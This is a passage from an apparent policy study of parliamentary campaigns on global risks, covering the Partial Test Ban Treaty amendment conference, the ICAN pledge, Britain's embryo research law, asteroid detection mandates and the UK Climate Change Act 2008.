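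The group survived anyway, largely because it had staff. Its supporters had formed an association in 1950, mainly to pay for a permanent secretariat, and its first clerk, Patrick Armstrong, worked with it for nearly 40 years. Membership fell to just over 100 by 1975 and below that by the mid-1980s. Burall claims that the group was "crucial" in exposing leaders such as Winston Churchill and Harold Macmillan to federalist ideas. His evidence is that both men spoke favourably of world authority, which they could have done without the group. The One World Trust counts Churchill among the members who founded it, but Burall says he never joined.

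### Parliamentarians for Global Action and the amendment clause

In 1951 the British group organised a conference that led to a world association of like-minded legislators, which was active into the early 1960s. A second international network, Parliamentarians for World Order, lasted longer. It began in 1978, according to Freeman's *25th Anniversary Commemorative Edition* (2003), and later became Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA). A former PGA writer recalls in *Case for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* that it brought together the few world federalist groups "clinging to life" in national parliaments. The main organiser was Nicholas Dunlop, a New Zealander in his twenties who was good at persuading politicians and donors.

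PGA kept the federalists' belief in international law but chose smaller demands. In the mid-1980s it began working for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the nuclear powers had moved their tests underground. The Reagan administration had suspended talks on a full ban. PGA's solution was to use Article II of the existing treaty, which set out how the parties could amend it:

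1. Any party could propose an amendment. The three depositary states (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had negotiated the treaty and kept its official texts) then had to circulate the proposal.
2. If at least a third of the parties asked for a conference, the depositaries had to convene one.
3. An amendment needed the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three depositaries.
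4. Once a majority of the parties had ratified the amendment, again including all three depositaries, it bound every party.

An amendment was attractive because, if adopted, it would bind countries that might refuse to sign a new treaty. *Bold New Conference for Test Ban by Amending Existing Treaty* (Faille, 1988) pointed out that the 116 parties included India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. None of those six had then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. But either Washington or London could veto the amendment alone. PGA could force the two governments to attend a conference and defend testing in public, but not to stop testing.

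Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA) drafted the amendment, according to its *1991 PGA Annual Report* (1991). Only a state could propose it, so the network, which had over 600 legislators by 1988, needed friendly governments. Its most important ally was Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Mexico and a few other non-nuclear states submitted the text on 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary.

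They then needed requests from 39 parties. The Mexican delegation at the UN led the search, with help from PGA and a coalition of peace groups. Togo joined after a nun in New York wrote to its president. In March 1989 Tanzania and Papua New Guinea brought the total to 40 (Faille 1989, *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!*). Faille was on PGA's staff by then, but he gave much of the credit to the Mexicans, which makes his account more believable.

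It helped that some PGA members moved into positions of power. Schrag writes in *The Year of Skirmishes* that PGA organised the states that had requested the conference into a caucus and suggested how to make the meeting worthwhile. PGA's former president, Sylvia Hernandez, had by then become one of the most senior officials in Mexico's governing party.

The Soviet Union supported the call for a conference, while the United States and Britain opposed it (Science for Peace). The depositaries still had to follow the rules, and in November 1989 they announced that the conference would open on 8 January 1991 (Hansard, 1989). Margaret Thatcher declined to meet a PGA delegation and left it to a junior minister (Hansard, *Nuclear Test Ban*). Britain sent four officials to New York and no minister (Hansard, 1991). Two days before the conference was due to end, the Labour MP John Reid tabled an early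 day motion supporting the amendment, and 37 MPs signed it (Reid, *Action For A Comprehensive Test Ban*, 1991).

A hundred states attended the two-week conference, during which the Gulf War began, but they did not adopt the amendment. A British minister told the Lords in February that a majority had passed a decision acknowledging the "complexity of the issues" and asking the conference's president to consult governments about resuming at an appropriate time (Hansard (1991)).

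### What the conference contributed to the 1996 treaty

PGA can fairly claim to have brought about the conference. It found the clause, wrote the text and helped to recruit the states, and the two governments that opposed the meeting would not have called it. Its claim to have influenced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is much weaker, because governments negotiated that treaty from 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, as a new agreement with its own monitoring system rather than an amendment to the old one.

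The timing also suggests other causes. The Bush administration still opposed limits on testing a year and a half after the conference, and accepted them only when Congress passed a moratorium in 1992. Britain, which by then tested its weapons in Nevada, had to stop too. The moratorium and the end of the Soviet Union, rather than the conference, explain why the two governments with a veto changed their policy.

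The conference may still have helped indirectly. It kept a complete test ban on the UN's agenda while the nuclear powers refused to negotiate one. It also gave the non-nuclear states practice in working together before 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty decided to extend it alongside a commitment to finish the test-ban treaty by 1996. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who worked on the amendment campaign, chaired the test-ban negotiations in Geneva in 1994. His role shows that the campaign's people and arguments carried over into the negotiations, but it does not show that the negotiations depended on them.

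PGA's approach had one advantage over the treaty that governments signed in 1996. That treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and in 2021 eight of them had not, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan (ICAN's *A Non-Nuclear Alliance*). India and Pakistan tested weapons underground in 1998. PGA's amendment would have made those tests illegal unless they had first withdrawn from the 1963 treaty.

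### The ICAN pledge

Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (PNND), a network founded in 2001, concentrated on nuclear weapons, while Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA) had widened its work to other subjects. PNND's members introduce resolutions in their own parliaments and press their governments to reduce nuclear risks. In 2013 and 2014, PNND supported a parliamentary appeal for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, coordinated the appeal.

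The states that wanted such a treaty gave nobody a veto, which avoided the problem that had defeated the test-ban amendment. In 2016 a UN working group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. It needed 50 ratifications and had only 19 in November 2018 (Sanders-Zakre, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Reaches 19 States-Parties*, 2018), but it came into force on 22 January 2021. By 2025 it had more than 70 states parties. But the treaty binds only the countries that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

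After the treaty was adopted, ICAN replaced its earlier appeal with a pledge. Signatories promise to "work for the signature and ratification of this landmark treaty" by their own countries. Any sitting member of a national, state or regional parliament can sign by emailing from an official account, and ICAN sends signatories news and suggestions for action. By September 2025, ICAN reported over 1,600 signatories.

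Many of the signatories come from countries that have refused to join the treaty. NuclearBan.US, an American campaign group, counted more than 1,000 in such countries, including 140 in the UK. Even if all 140 sat at Westminster, they would be only about a tenth of MPs and peers, and some probably belonged to the devolved parliaments. The British government boycotted the negotiations and says it will never sign the treaty, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

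In Italy, more than 200 members of parliament signed, about a fifth of the two chambers at the time. The news agency Pressenza reported that they came from most parties, with the largest group from the Democratic Party, then the main party of government. Italy has not joined either. It belongs to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence, and hosts American nuclear bombs.

| Country | Reported signatories | Joined the treaty? |
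|---|---|---|
| Italy | more than 200 | No |
| United Kingdom | 140 | No |

These figures do not show that pledges fail. Campaigners have most reason to collect signatures where a government refuses to sign the treaty, and little reason where ministers already support it, so a country may have many signatories because its government opposes the treaty. The total can also overstate current support, because legislators lose their seats. CND Cymru's *Parliamentary Pledge*, a list of the Welsh signatories, puts former signatories in a separate section.

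A signature is named support, the second step on the scale. Campaigners can use it to identify whom to ask for a parliamentary question or a debate, and voters can quote the promise back to the member who signed. But an opposition member who signs does not have to answer to NATO allies or pay for a change in defence policy. In Britain, ministers decide whether to sign a treaty. Parliament can delay ratification but cannot make the government sign, so even a majority of MPs would have to persuade ministers or replace them.

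A better test of a pledge is what its supporters do in office. Italy's Democratic Party lost power in 2018 but was back in government from 2019 to 2022, and Italy still did not sign the treaty. In Australia, Anthony Albanese persuaded the Labor Party's conference in 2018 to promise that a Labor government would sign and ratify it, subject to conditions. He became prime minister in 2022, and his government sent observers to the treaty's meetings but had not signed by 2025.

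## Embryo research and asteroid impacts: two campaigns led by scientists, 1984–2005

British legislators of all parties came to accept embryo research, then an unfamiliar technology, within five years, after scientists set out to persuade them. This makes the campaign a useful comparison, even though embryo research was not an existential risk. Over the following decade, other scientists asked politicians to look for asteroids, which could end civilisation. They met less resistance but had much more trouble getting what they asked for.

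### The Warnock report and Powell's bill

The birth of Louise Brown in 1978 showed that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, could produce a healthy child. IVF also allowed scientists to experiment on human embryos, and no British law covered this research. The government appointed a committee chaired by the moral philosopher Mary Warnock, which made 63 recommendations in its 1984 report. They included a statutory body to license treatment and research, and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, an account of a 2023 lecture by the obstetrician Peter Braude, lists the Medical Research Council, the Royal Society and the Church of England among those who welcomed the report. The Catholic Church, pro-life groups and many politicians opposed it.

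Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, acted before the government did. His private member's bill, the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to place it in a patient, and would have required the Secretary of State's authority for every IVF treatment. Braude recalls that opponents of abortion withdrew their own bills to make way for it. The nine supporters named in Hansard (1984) included Conservative, Labour, Liberal and Scottish National MPs.

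Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985) records that MPs began the sitting on 15 February 1985 by presenting petitions to protect the embryo, including one from more than 1,000 people in Kettering. They then voted by 238 to 66 to give Powell's bill a second reading, which approves a bill's general principle. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the majority had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise. According to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985), the Leader of the House, the Chief Whip and the Conservative Party chairman voted for the bill, but most of the Cabinet abstained.

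The bill would have outlawed two research programmes that the Medical Research Council was already funding. Braude, who worked on one of them, wrote to warn the council and then, with its support, brought together scientists and clinicians to advise MPs. The group wrote briefs on the amendments and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night while MPs dealt with them.

Opponents of Powell's bill in the Commons defeated it by using up the time. After long speeches had stalled it, the Conservative MP Andrew Bowden proposed on Friday 7 June 1985 that the House sit for as long as it took to finish the bill. He did not begin speaking until 2.15 pm (Hansard, 1985), after a debate about calling a by-election in Brecon and Radnor that fills more than 25,000 words in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). The Conservative MP Ken Hargreaves revived the bill the next year and complained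 in Hansard that opponents were determined to prevent even a debate.

The scientists' briefs may have given the minority material for its speeches, but they had not yet changed many minds. The large majority lost because private member's bills are easy to block.

### Progress and the free vote of April 1990

The scientists expected another attempt, so they turned their lobby into a permanent campaign. They launched Progress in November 1985, according to AIM25's archive guide, *PROGRESS Campaign for Research into Human Reproduction*. Progress regularly advised MPs on embryology and on what research might do for patients. The registered cross-party group, the All-Party Parliamentary Pro-Life Group, was on the side that eventually lost. Progress' *Freedom to choose* (1990) was a 15-page reply to a pamphlet by that group.

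Some politicians went to see the work. Virginia Bottomley, the health minister, told the Commons that she had visited the Rosie maternity hospital in Cambridge to talk to patients and staff, though she did not say who had arranged the visit. Patients also wrote to their MPs. Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, assumed that every member had received pleas from people who could not have children.

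In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and approved research projects. In 1990 Bottomley said she knew of no embryo research in the country that had gone ahead without its approval. The government held a consultation in December 1986, and 70 per cent of the responses supported Warnock's proposal for a statutory licensing body. It published its plans in 1987 and promised Parliament a free vote on research, meaning that party whips would not tell members how to vote.

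To keep that promise, the government drafted its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing research and one forbidding it. The Lords chose to allow it. The Leader of the House then tabled amendments that would reverse their decision, so that MPs would have the same choice, and Clarke told the House that the government had no collective view. The Commons debated the question on 23 April 1990. Hansard records that it rejected the research ban by 364 to 193 and, minutes later, approved the clause allowing licensed research by 362 to 189. The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote* gives the first vote as 366 to 195, the same result with the two tellers on each side added.

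Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and Paddy Ashdown, who led the three largest parties, all voted against the ban. Its supporters were at least as varied, including the Conservative Norman Tebbit, Labour's George Galloway, the unionist Ian Paisley and the Irish nationalist Seamus Mallon.

The bill became law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991. Anyone who creates or uses an embryo outside the body without a licence commits a crime. Under the bill that MPs approved, each research licence covered a single project and had to serve one of five purposes:

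- treating infertility;
- understanding congenital disease;
- understanding miscarriage;
- improving contraception;
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation.

The authority could vary, suspend or revoke a licence. Progress closed after winning the law it had campaigned for, and an educational trust took over its teaching work in 1992.

### Why the majority changed

Only 304 MPs voted in February 1985, fewer than half the House, while 557 did so in April 1990. Support for a ban fell by 45 votes and opposition to it rose by 298. Most of those extra opposition votes must have come from people who had not voted on Powell's bill or had not been in the Commons at the time, rather than from MPs who had changed sides. There had been a general election in between. Some members did change their minds, however. The sociologist Michael Mulkay's *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997),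 the main study of the campaign, concludes that the scientists won over many undecided members and a "substantial number" who had at first been firmly opposed.

Mulkay attributes their success to several factors, including education. In 1985 few MPs knew what an early embryo was, but five years later MPs could argue about when its cells begin to specialise. The scientists were also almost unanimous. Harriet Harman, speaking for Labour, told the Commons that the Royal Society had asked its 2,000 fellows about embryo research and only three had expressed doubts. But the most direct testimony about the briefings comes from Braude, who helped write them. Opponents of the research also distributed pamphlets, and informed members such as Powell's ally Bernard Braine did not change sides.

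The 14-day limit gave undecided members a position between unrestricted research and a ban. At about 14 days, a line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. Before then, nobody can tell which cells will form the foetus and which the placenta, and the embryo may still split into twins. Clarke said he could not regard something at that stage as a person whom the criminal law must protect. When the Liberal Democrat David Alton asked whether full legal protection should therefore begin at two weeks, Clarke said no, because development was continuous, and he thought 14 days was simply a sensible place to stop.

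The limit made no difference to members who believed that life begins at fertilisation. Some also predicted that scientists would soon ask for more. They were partly right, because ministers changed the permitted purposes by order in December 2000, but the 14-day limit was still in force when Braude gave his lecture in 2023.

The scientists also used a new word, "pre-embryo", for the embryo up to 14 days old. The Medical Research Council published a leaflet called *Why Pre-embryo Research?*, which survives in Wellcome Collection's *Subfertility* file. The objection to the term is that Parliament had to decide whether an embryo deserved protection, and scientists could not settle that by renaming it. A biologist could reply that the stage needs its own name because only a few of the early cells go on to form the embryo proper. The word probably helped the scientists more in leaflets than in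 the final vote. Harman used it in the 1990 debate, but the bill referred to embryos, and Clarke argued for research while speaking of "the early embryo".

Robert Winston's group at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced that it had learned to test IVF embryos before placing them in the womb. In families with a disease that affects only boys, such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy, doctors could implant only female embryos. Braude calls the announcement "fortuitous" and a key factor, because screening was hard to vote against. David Steel, the former Liberal leader, read the House the argument of a mother whose child had the disease. She wrote that if MPs banned the research, parents like her would still be able to have an abortion later in pregnancy, which she thought was worse.

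Opponents tried to separate screening from research. Four days before the vote, the Conservative MP Ann Winterton tabled an early day motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), pointing out that the bill would allow clinics to screen embryos even if MPs banned research. Only nine MPs signed it. Clarke accepted that the existing treatment could continue, but said Winston would argue that he could never have developed it without research. The news from Hammersmith probably added to the majority, but the Lords had already voted the same way before the April publicity.

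The government's delay may have mattered more than any of this. If it had introduced its bill in the spring of 1985, the House that had just backed Powell would probably have banned research. According to Mulkay, ministers said they had to stay neutral and wait for a consensus. *Fertile ground for debate* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of his book, says the government tacitly supported the scientists by delaying until opinion shifted. The split over Powell's bill makes the ministers' explanation believable too. Either way, the delay gave Progress time to work, the voluntary authority time to build a record and the Hammersmith group time to get results.

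The same review faults Mulkay's research for relying entirely on documents. Interviews with MPs who had changed sides might have shown whether a briefing, a constituent or a newspaper had persuaded them. Without such interviews, the best-supported conclusion is that the delay and the 14-day limit made persuasion possible, and that Progress and the doctors used the opportunity well.

### Lembit Öpik and the British asteroid task force

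Asteroid scientists had a different problem, because politicians found their subject funny. Lembit Öpik, the Liberal Democrat MP for Montgomeryshire, was the grandson of an astronomer at the Armagh observatory in Northern Ireland who had specialised in impacts. When he first asked which department was responsible for asteroids, the Ministry of Defence sent him to the environment department, which sent him to the Home Office, which suggested the Department of Trade and Industry, and a Commons librarian wondered whether he had tried the Archbishop of Canterbury.

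Öpik told this story in a short late-night debate on 3 March 1999 (Hansard 1999). He used the jokes to hold the House's attention for a serious case. An object a kilometre wide would destroy an area the size of Germany and darken the sky enough to ruin harvests, and astronomers were tracking only about a tenth of such objects. With several years' warning, a rocket or a nuclear explosion could push one off course. He put the cost of a British centre and a feasibility study at £4.56 million over ten years, less than 2 per cent of the cost of the Millennium Dome, but he asked the minister only to arrange meetings with the experts.

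John Battle, the minister, replied that an object more than half a mile across hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years. He promised to take the subject seriously and to raise it with Lord Sainsbury, the science minister. On 4 January 2000 Sainsbury set up a three-member task force under Harry Atkinson.

The evidence that Öpik helped bring this about is good. Task Force on Potentially Hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000), the three members' report from that September, mentions the 1999 debate as the step before their appointment. Europhysics News (2001) says the appointment followed his prompting. In the Lords, a peer quoted in Hansard (2001) praised Sainsbury for lifting the subject above the "giggle barrier" and wanted Öpik's name added to the report's list of distinguished figures. Öpik had some help, as Spaceguard UK's *Task force to report on 'deep impact' asteroid threat* (2000) also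 claims credit for the pressure group's own four-year campaign. But he had no large coalition behind him, and a good speech and a sympathetic minister were enough for one MP to obtain an inquiry.

The task force made 14 recommendations. The government's reply in February 2001 agreed with many of them but promised no money (Foust, 2001, *British government responds to NEO task force report*). The government declined to address ways of deflecting asteroids until astronomers had found more of them. Sainsbury told the Lords that he could hardly justify much new spending on a risk of this kind, according to Times Higher Education.

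UK Government (2005), an official update, went through the recommendations one by one. These were the results for the main ones:

| Recommendation | Position in January 2005 |
|---|---|
| A new 3-metre survey telescope in the southern hemisphere | No plans to build one |
| A 1-metre telescope on La Palma working only on tracking these objects | Rejected; observers got the equivalent of five nights on two telescopes, worth £25,000, and later a modest programme on the newer Faulkes telescopes |
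| Small amounts of telescope time to study what the objects are made of | About one night a year from 1999 to 2002, worth £6,000 in all |
| A series of small spacecraft to visit different objects | European studies, including one with British leaders |
| An international body, perhaps like the UN's climate panel | No case for a new body; talks continued in existing ones |
| One department in charge of policy | The British National Space Centre took the lead |
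| A British centre to coordinate research and inform the public | An information centre in Leicester, with exhibits elsewhere |

The government clearly carried out the recommendation for a lead body and much of the one on public information, both among the cheapest. The studies of composition had begun in 1999, before the task force existed. Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, told Öpik that her department had committed about £460,000 to the subject between January 2001 and March 2004 (Hansard, 2003). His own plan would have cost roughly that much in a single year.

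In 2008 an MP asked how many of the task force's recommendations the government had implemented. The answer in Hansard's *Near Earth Objects Task Force* (2008) gave no number. The government said that by 2005 there was "limited value" in revisiting the recommendations, and pointed instead to a UN working group with a British chairman.

### NASA's target for 2020

In the United States, the campaign led Congress to place a legal duty on NASA. Astronomers put their case to congressional committees in the early 1990s, and in July 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, producing fireballs as big as the Earth. That year Congress directed NASA to plan a survey that would find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across within ten years. The search began in 1998 with existing US Air Force telescopes, and the deadline moved to 2008. The National Academies' *Defending Planet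 Earth* (2010) says that NASA was close to the target by 2009, and NASA says it met the target in 2010.

Congress then set NASA the much harder target of finding smaller asteroids. These cannot end civilisation, but one 140 metres across could devastate a region, and there are far more of them. U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2005* (2005) included the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which a Republican Congress named after a Democrat, a former chairman of the House science committee who had died in 1999. The text, in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), describes near-Earth objects as "a serious and credible threat to humankind". It required NASA to survey objects at least 140 metres in diameter, with the goal of cataloguing 90 per cent of them within 15 years, by 30 December 2020.

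The law was an authorisation act, so it could set the target but not supply the money. It required NASA to send Congress a recommended plan and a budget within a year. But in 2010 the National Research Council found that the administration had not requested the money to complete the survey and Congress had not appropriated it (Clark, 2010, *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*).

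NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin, and Congress acknowledged this in a 2022 law. The official figure closest in date to the deadline puts the share found at about 40 per cent. It comes from a 2021 NASA announcement, reprinted by I-Connect007 as *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*. According to David, the subcommittee's chairman said at a House hearing in May 2025 that NASA had estimated the share at about 44 per cent the previous September.

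The most recent count is less certain. *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives a NASA tally from early 2026 of 11,493 objects out of an estimated 25,000, or 46 per cent. It also says that "about 40%" have been found and 15,000 are missing, so it seems to mix an exact count with older round numbers. By either percentage, NASA had found about half of what the law called for.

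Asteroids are hard to find partly because many are as dark as coal, and telescopes on the ground search for reflected sunlight. Mainzer (2025), in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, explained that NASA had missed the target because it had not yet deployed telescopes sensitive enough to see faint objects far from Earth. The solution is an infrared telescope in space that detects the asteroids' heat. Mainzer leads the mission to build one, NEO Surveyor, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but the National Academies have also reached it more than once.

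The lack of money did so much damage because a space telescope costs far more than a survey with existing instruments. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), funding constraints forced NASA to replan NEO Surveyor in 2022, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Work has since gone better, and NASA (2026) gives the earliest launch date as September 2027. The inspector general expects the telescope to need 10 to 12 years to finish the survey, so even with an early launch, NASA would not meet its 2020 target until the late 2030s.

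### A regulator with powers and a target without money

The British embryo law and the American asteroid law were both enacted, but only the embryo law reached the last step of the outcome scale on time. It mainly restricted researchers, who had to obtain a licence or risk prosecution, and a licensing system was already running when Parliament made it compulsory. The law could therefore take effect without anyone inventing or building anything.

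The 2005 Act set NASA a target it did not have the equipment to meet. The target could not be enforced by prosecution, and neither NASA nor Congress faced any consequences when the deadline passed. Members of Congress could support the target in 2005 without voting for a telescope, and most of the people who would have to explain the failure in 2020 had not been involved in setting it. The argument over embryos was bitter, but it forced MPs to settle in detail what the regulator could permit and forbid before they voted.

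Targets can still help, however. NASA came close to meeting the first one on time because telescopes that could find large asteroids already existed. The second gave supporters of the NEO Surveyor telescope a legal obligation to cite in budget debates. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators cited both mandates when they asked for at least $320 million for the telescope in the 2026 budget. Supporters still had to request this money 20 years after Congress made the survey a legal duty, and NASA projects that spending on planetary defence will fall sharply after 2027.

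## The UK Climate Change Act: a long-term risk law won across parties, 2005–2008, and its later fate

Like NASA's asteroid target, the Climate Change Act 2008 set a goal for a date decades away, but it also created regular checks on progress. Campaigners wrote the first draft, MPs from three parties introduced it, and only three MPs voted against the final version. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act, although most of their MPs had once backed the idea. Scientists disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk, but it is clearly a global catastrophic one. The motion the campaign used to recruit MPs called climate change "a threat to civilisation".

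### The Big Ask

British emissions fell in the 1990s, when power companies switched from coal to gas, and then levelled off. By 2004 the Labour government looked likely to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2010. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner at Friends of the Earth, thought a target for a single year was a bad way to make policy in any case.

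Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to emit 80 in the tenth year. If it waits until the tenth year to cut, it emits 980 units in total. If it cuts two units every year, it meets the same target but emits only 890. Worthington wanted the law to limit total emissions over each period, and she called this limit a carbon budget. She took the idea from the Kyoto Protocol, the international climate treaty of 1997.

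*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, is the fullest account of what followed. Carter is a political scientist, and Childs helped to run the campaign, so he had inside information but also an interest in the charity's success. Worthington and the charity's parliamentary campaigner, Martyn Williams, thought of a climate bill while talking in an office stairwell in late 2004. Williams then wrote a two-page draft that required the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3 per cent every year and report annually to Parliament. Ministers who repeatedly failed would lose pay.

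The draft did not say how to make the emissions cuts. Friends of the Earth chose not to rule out nuclear power, because a row about it would have distracted from the bill. The campaigners wrote the draft like a private member's bill but wanted the government to adopt it, since a backbencher could not pass a bill on this scale.

At first, Greenpeace rejected the idea, and WWF and the bird charity RSPB waited to see how it went. Friends of the Earth shut down many of its other campaigns to pay for this one, which it called the Big Ask.

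On 7 April 2005, a month before a general election, Labour's Michael Meacher and the Conservative John Gummer, both former environment ministers, introduced the draft in the Commons with the Liberal Democrat Norman Baker. The bill had no time to pass, but after the election the three MPs put their names at the top of an early day motion, EDM 178, calling for a law with annual cuts of 3 per cent.

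Local groups then collected postcards from constituents asking their MP to support the bill. According to Carter and Childs, about 200 postcards seemed enough to make an MP sign the motion. More than 200 MPs signed within two months and about 300 within a year. The total reached 412 in November 2006, including a majority of each party's MPs, and was then the fifth highest for any early day motion since 1939. Friends of the Earth says that nearly 200,000 people contacted their MPs during the campaign.

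The singer Thom Yorke of Radiohead brought the campaign publicity, and the Co-operative Bank helped to fund it. Friends of the Earth also gathered allies outside the environmental movement. *Support for consensus on climate action gathers speed*, a statement from the period, lists Christian Aid, Help the Aged and the Combined Heat and Power Association among the supporters of a related Liberal Democrat and Conservative initiative. Relations with Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, were less easy, partly because Friends of the Earth was protective of its own idea.

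### From refusal to the Queen's Speech

The government resisted for more than a year. When the campaign began in May 2005, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected a new law in a television interview with Yorke. In December David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives and made the environment central to his attempt to improve the party's image. Later that month Chancellor Gordon Brown, who hoped to be the next prime minister, invited environmental groups to Downing Street. He advised them to mobilise the public to make it politically easier for ministers to act.

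David Miliband replaced Beckett in May 2006. He was more interested in personal carbon budgets, and his advisers doubted that a climate law was the right approach. On 1 September Cameron appeared with Tony Juniper, the director of Friends of the Earth, and called for a bill. Chris Huhne, the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman, backed it the same day. Within six weeks Miliband had told Parliament that the government would legislate. The Queen's Speech of 15 November, which set out the government's programme for the year, included a climate bill.

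### The fight over the contents

The draft bill of March 2007 aimed to cut emissions by 60 per cent by 2050. Friends of the Earth asked for an 80 per cent cut, legally binding annual targets, and the inclusion of aviation and shipping.

It lost on annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because a single cold winter could make a government miss one. Worthington, whom he had hired to help draft the bill, also thought they distracted from steady long-term cuts.

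The 80 per cent target took longer. In February 2008 the Lords rejected it by 150 to 53, according to UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill [HL]* (2008). A new motion for a tougher bill, *Climate Change Bill* (2008), won the support of 260 MPs, though five later withdrew. But the government waited for advice from the new Committee on Climate Change, which Brown, by then prime minister, had asked to review the target. The committee recommended 80 per cent, and Ed Miliband, David's brother and the first secretary of state for energy and climate change, accepted its advice in October 2008.

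Carter and Childs also count aviation and shipping as a victory, but this overstates what the Act required. AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are 'taken account of'* (2008) explained that ministers had to take these emissions into account when setting carbon budgets but did not have to include them. The government formally added aviation and shipping only in June 2026, starting with the sixth carbon budget, according to the debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

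The vote that most threatened the bill came in the Lords on 31 March 2008. The Conservative Lord Crickhowell wanted to replace the minister's duty to meet the 2050 target with a duty to prepare policies that the minister reasonably expected to meet it. A government could then have missed the target without breaking the law. His amendment failed by 132 votes to 130, according to UK Parliament, though the Commons could have reversed it if it had passed.

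MPs approved the bill's general principle by 344 to 3 on 9 June, but some Conservatives were reluctant. Two days later, the Labour MP Colin Challen tabled a motion, *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008), pointing out that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for the bill. Challen was trying to embarrass the Conservatives, but Local Transport Today's *Climate Bill rolls on despite warnings of impracticality* (2008) also reported "serious misgivings" among a small group of them.

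The final Commons vote, on 28 October, was 463 to 3. Climate Emergency News (2008) names the three opponents as the Conservatives Christopher Chope, Andrew Tyrie and Peter Lilley. Lilley, who had signed EDM 178 two years earlier, told the House that it was snowing outside. The Lords accepted the first of the Commons amendments by 190 to 16 on 17 November (UK Parliament), and the bill received royal assent later that month.

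### How the Act binds later governments

Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) describe the Act as the first national framework law on climate change anywhere. It has three main parts:

- a legal duty on the government to meet the 2050 target;
- carbon budgets, each of which caps total emissions over five years;
- an independent expert committee, now called the Climate Change Committee, which advises on the budgets and reports to Parliament on progress.

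The committee first recommends the size of a budget. Ministers can choose a higher or lower figure, but both Houses must approve it before it becomes law, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains. Parliament sets budgets long in advance. The seventh, which MPs approved in 2026, covers 2038 to 2042, so it limits emissions under future governments.

The Act left out the draft's penalty on ministers' pay. If a government falls behind, the committee criticises it in public, and campaigners can ask a court to rule that its plans are unlawful, as Friends of the Earth did successfully in 2022 and 2024. These checks make it embarrassing to ignore the target, but a later Parliament can still repeal the Act with an ordinary majority.

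Emissions have continued to fall, though the Act is only one reason. Gransaull and colleagues report that emissions from electricity generation fell by 71 per cent between 1990 and 2019 because of the phase-out of coal and investment in renewable energy. *A hard Act to follow*, a study of British climate governance, warns that concentrating on the Act can obscure the importance of European Union rules in force at the same time. The Act still reached the last step on the outcome scale, because the committee exists and successive governments have set the budgets.

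### Competing explanations

Carter and Childs call Friends of the Earth a "policy entrepreneur", a term from the political scientist John Kingdon. In Kingdon's theory, problems, possible solutions and the political mood usually develop separately, and a big change becomes possible when someone brings them together at the right moment. Friends of the Earth had a finished proposal when both main parties wanted to look green.

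The order of events suggests that Cameron's support finally moved the government. About 300 MPs had signed the motion by May 2006 and the government had not changed its position, but it gave way within six weeks of Cameron's appearance with Juniper. According to Carter and Childs, David Miliband said privately that Labour could not be "the only party not supporting this idea". The remark is credible partly because it is unflattering to him. It also shows that the other parties' support mattered so much because ministers were afraid of standing alone.

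Cameron might well have looked for green policies without the campaign, but not necessarily a climate law. Friends of the Earth lobbied people close to him and gave him a bill that already had hundreds of supporters. The campaign therefore probably deserves more credit for the form of the policy than for the parties' sudden interest in the environment.

The wording of the Act supports this. Its five-year budgets follow Worthington's original idea, although this is slightly weaker evidence because she borrowed the idea from Kyoto. Its independent committee appeared in the model bill that Cameron published in October 2006, which otherwise resembled Friends of the Earth's draft. The charity's preferred mechanism, binding annual targets, is not in the Act.

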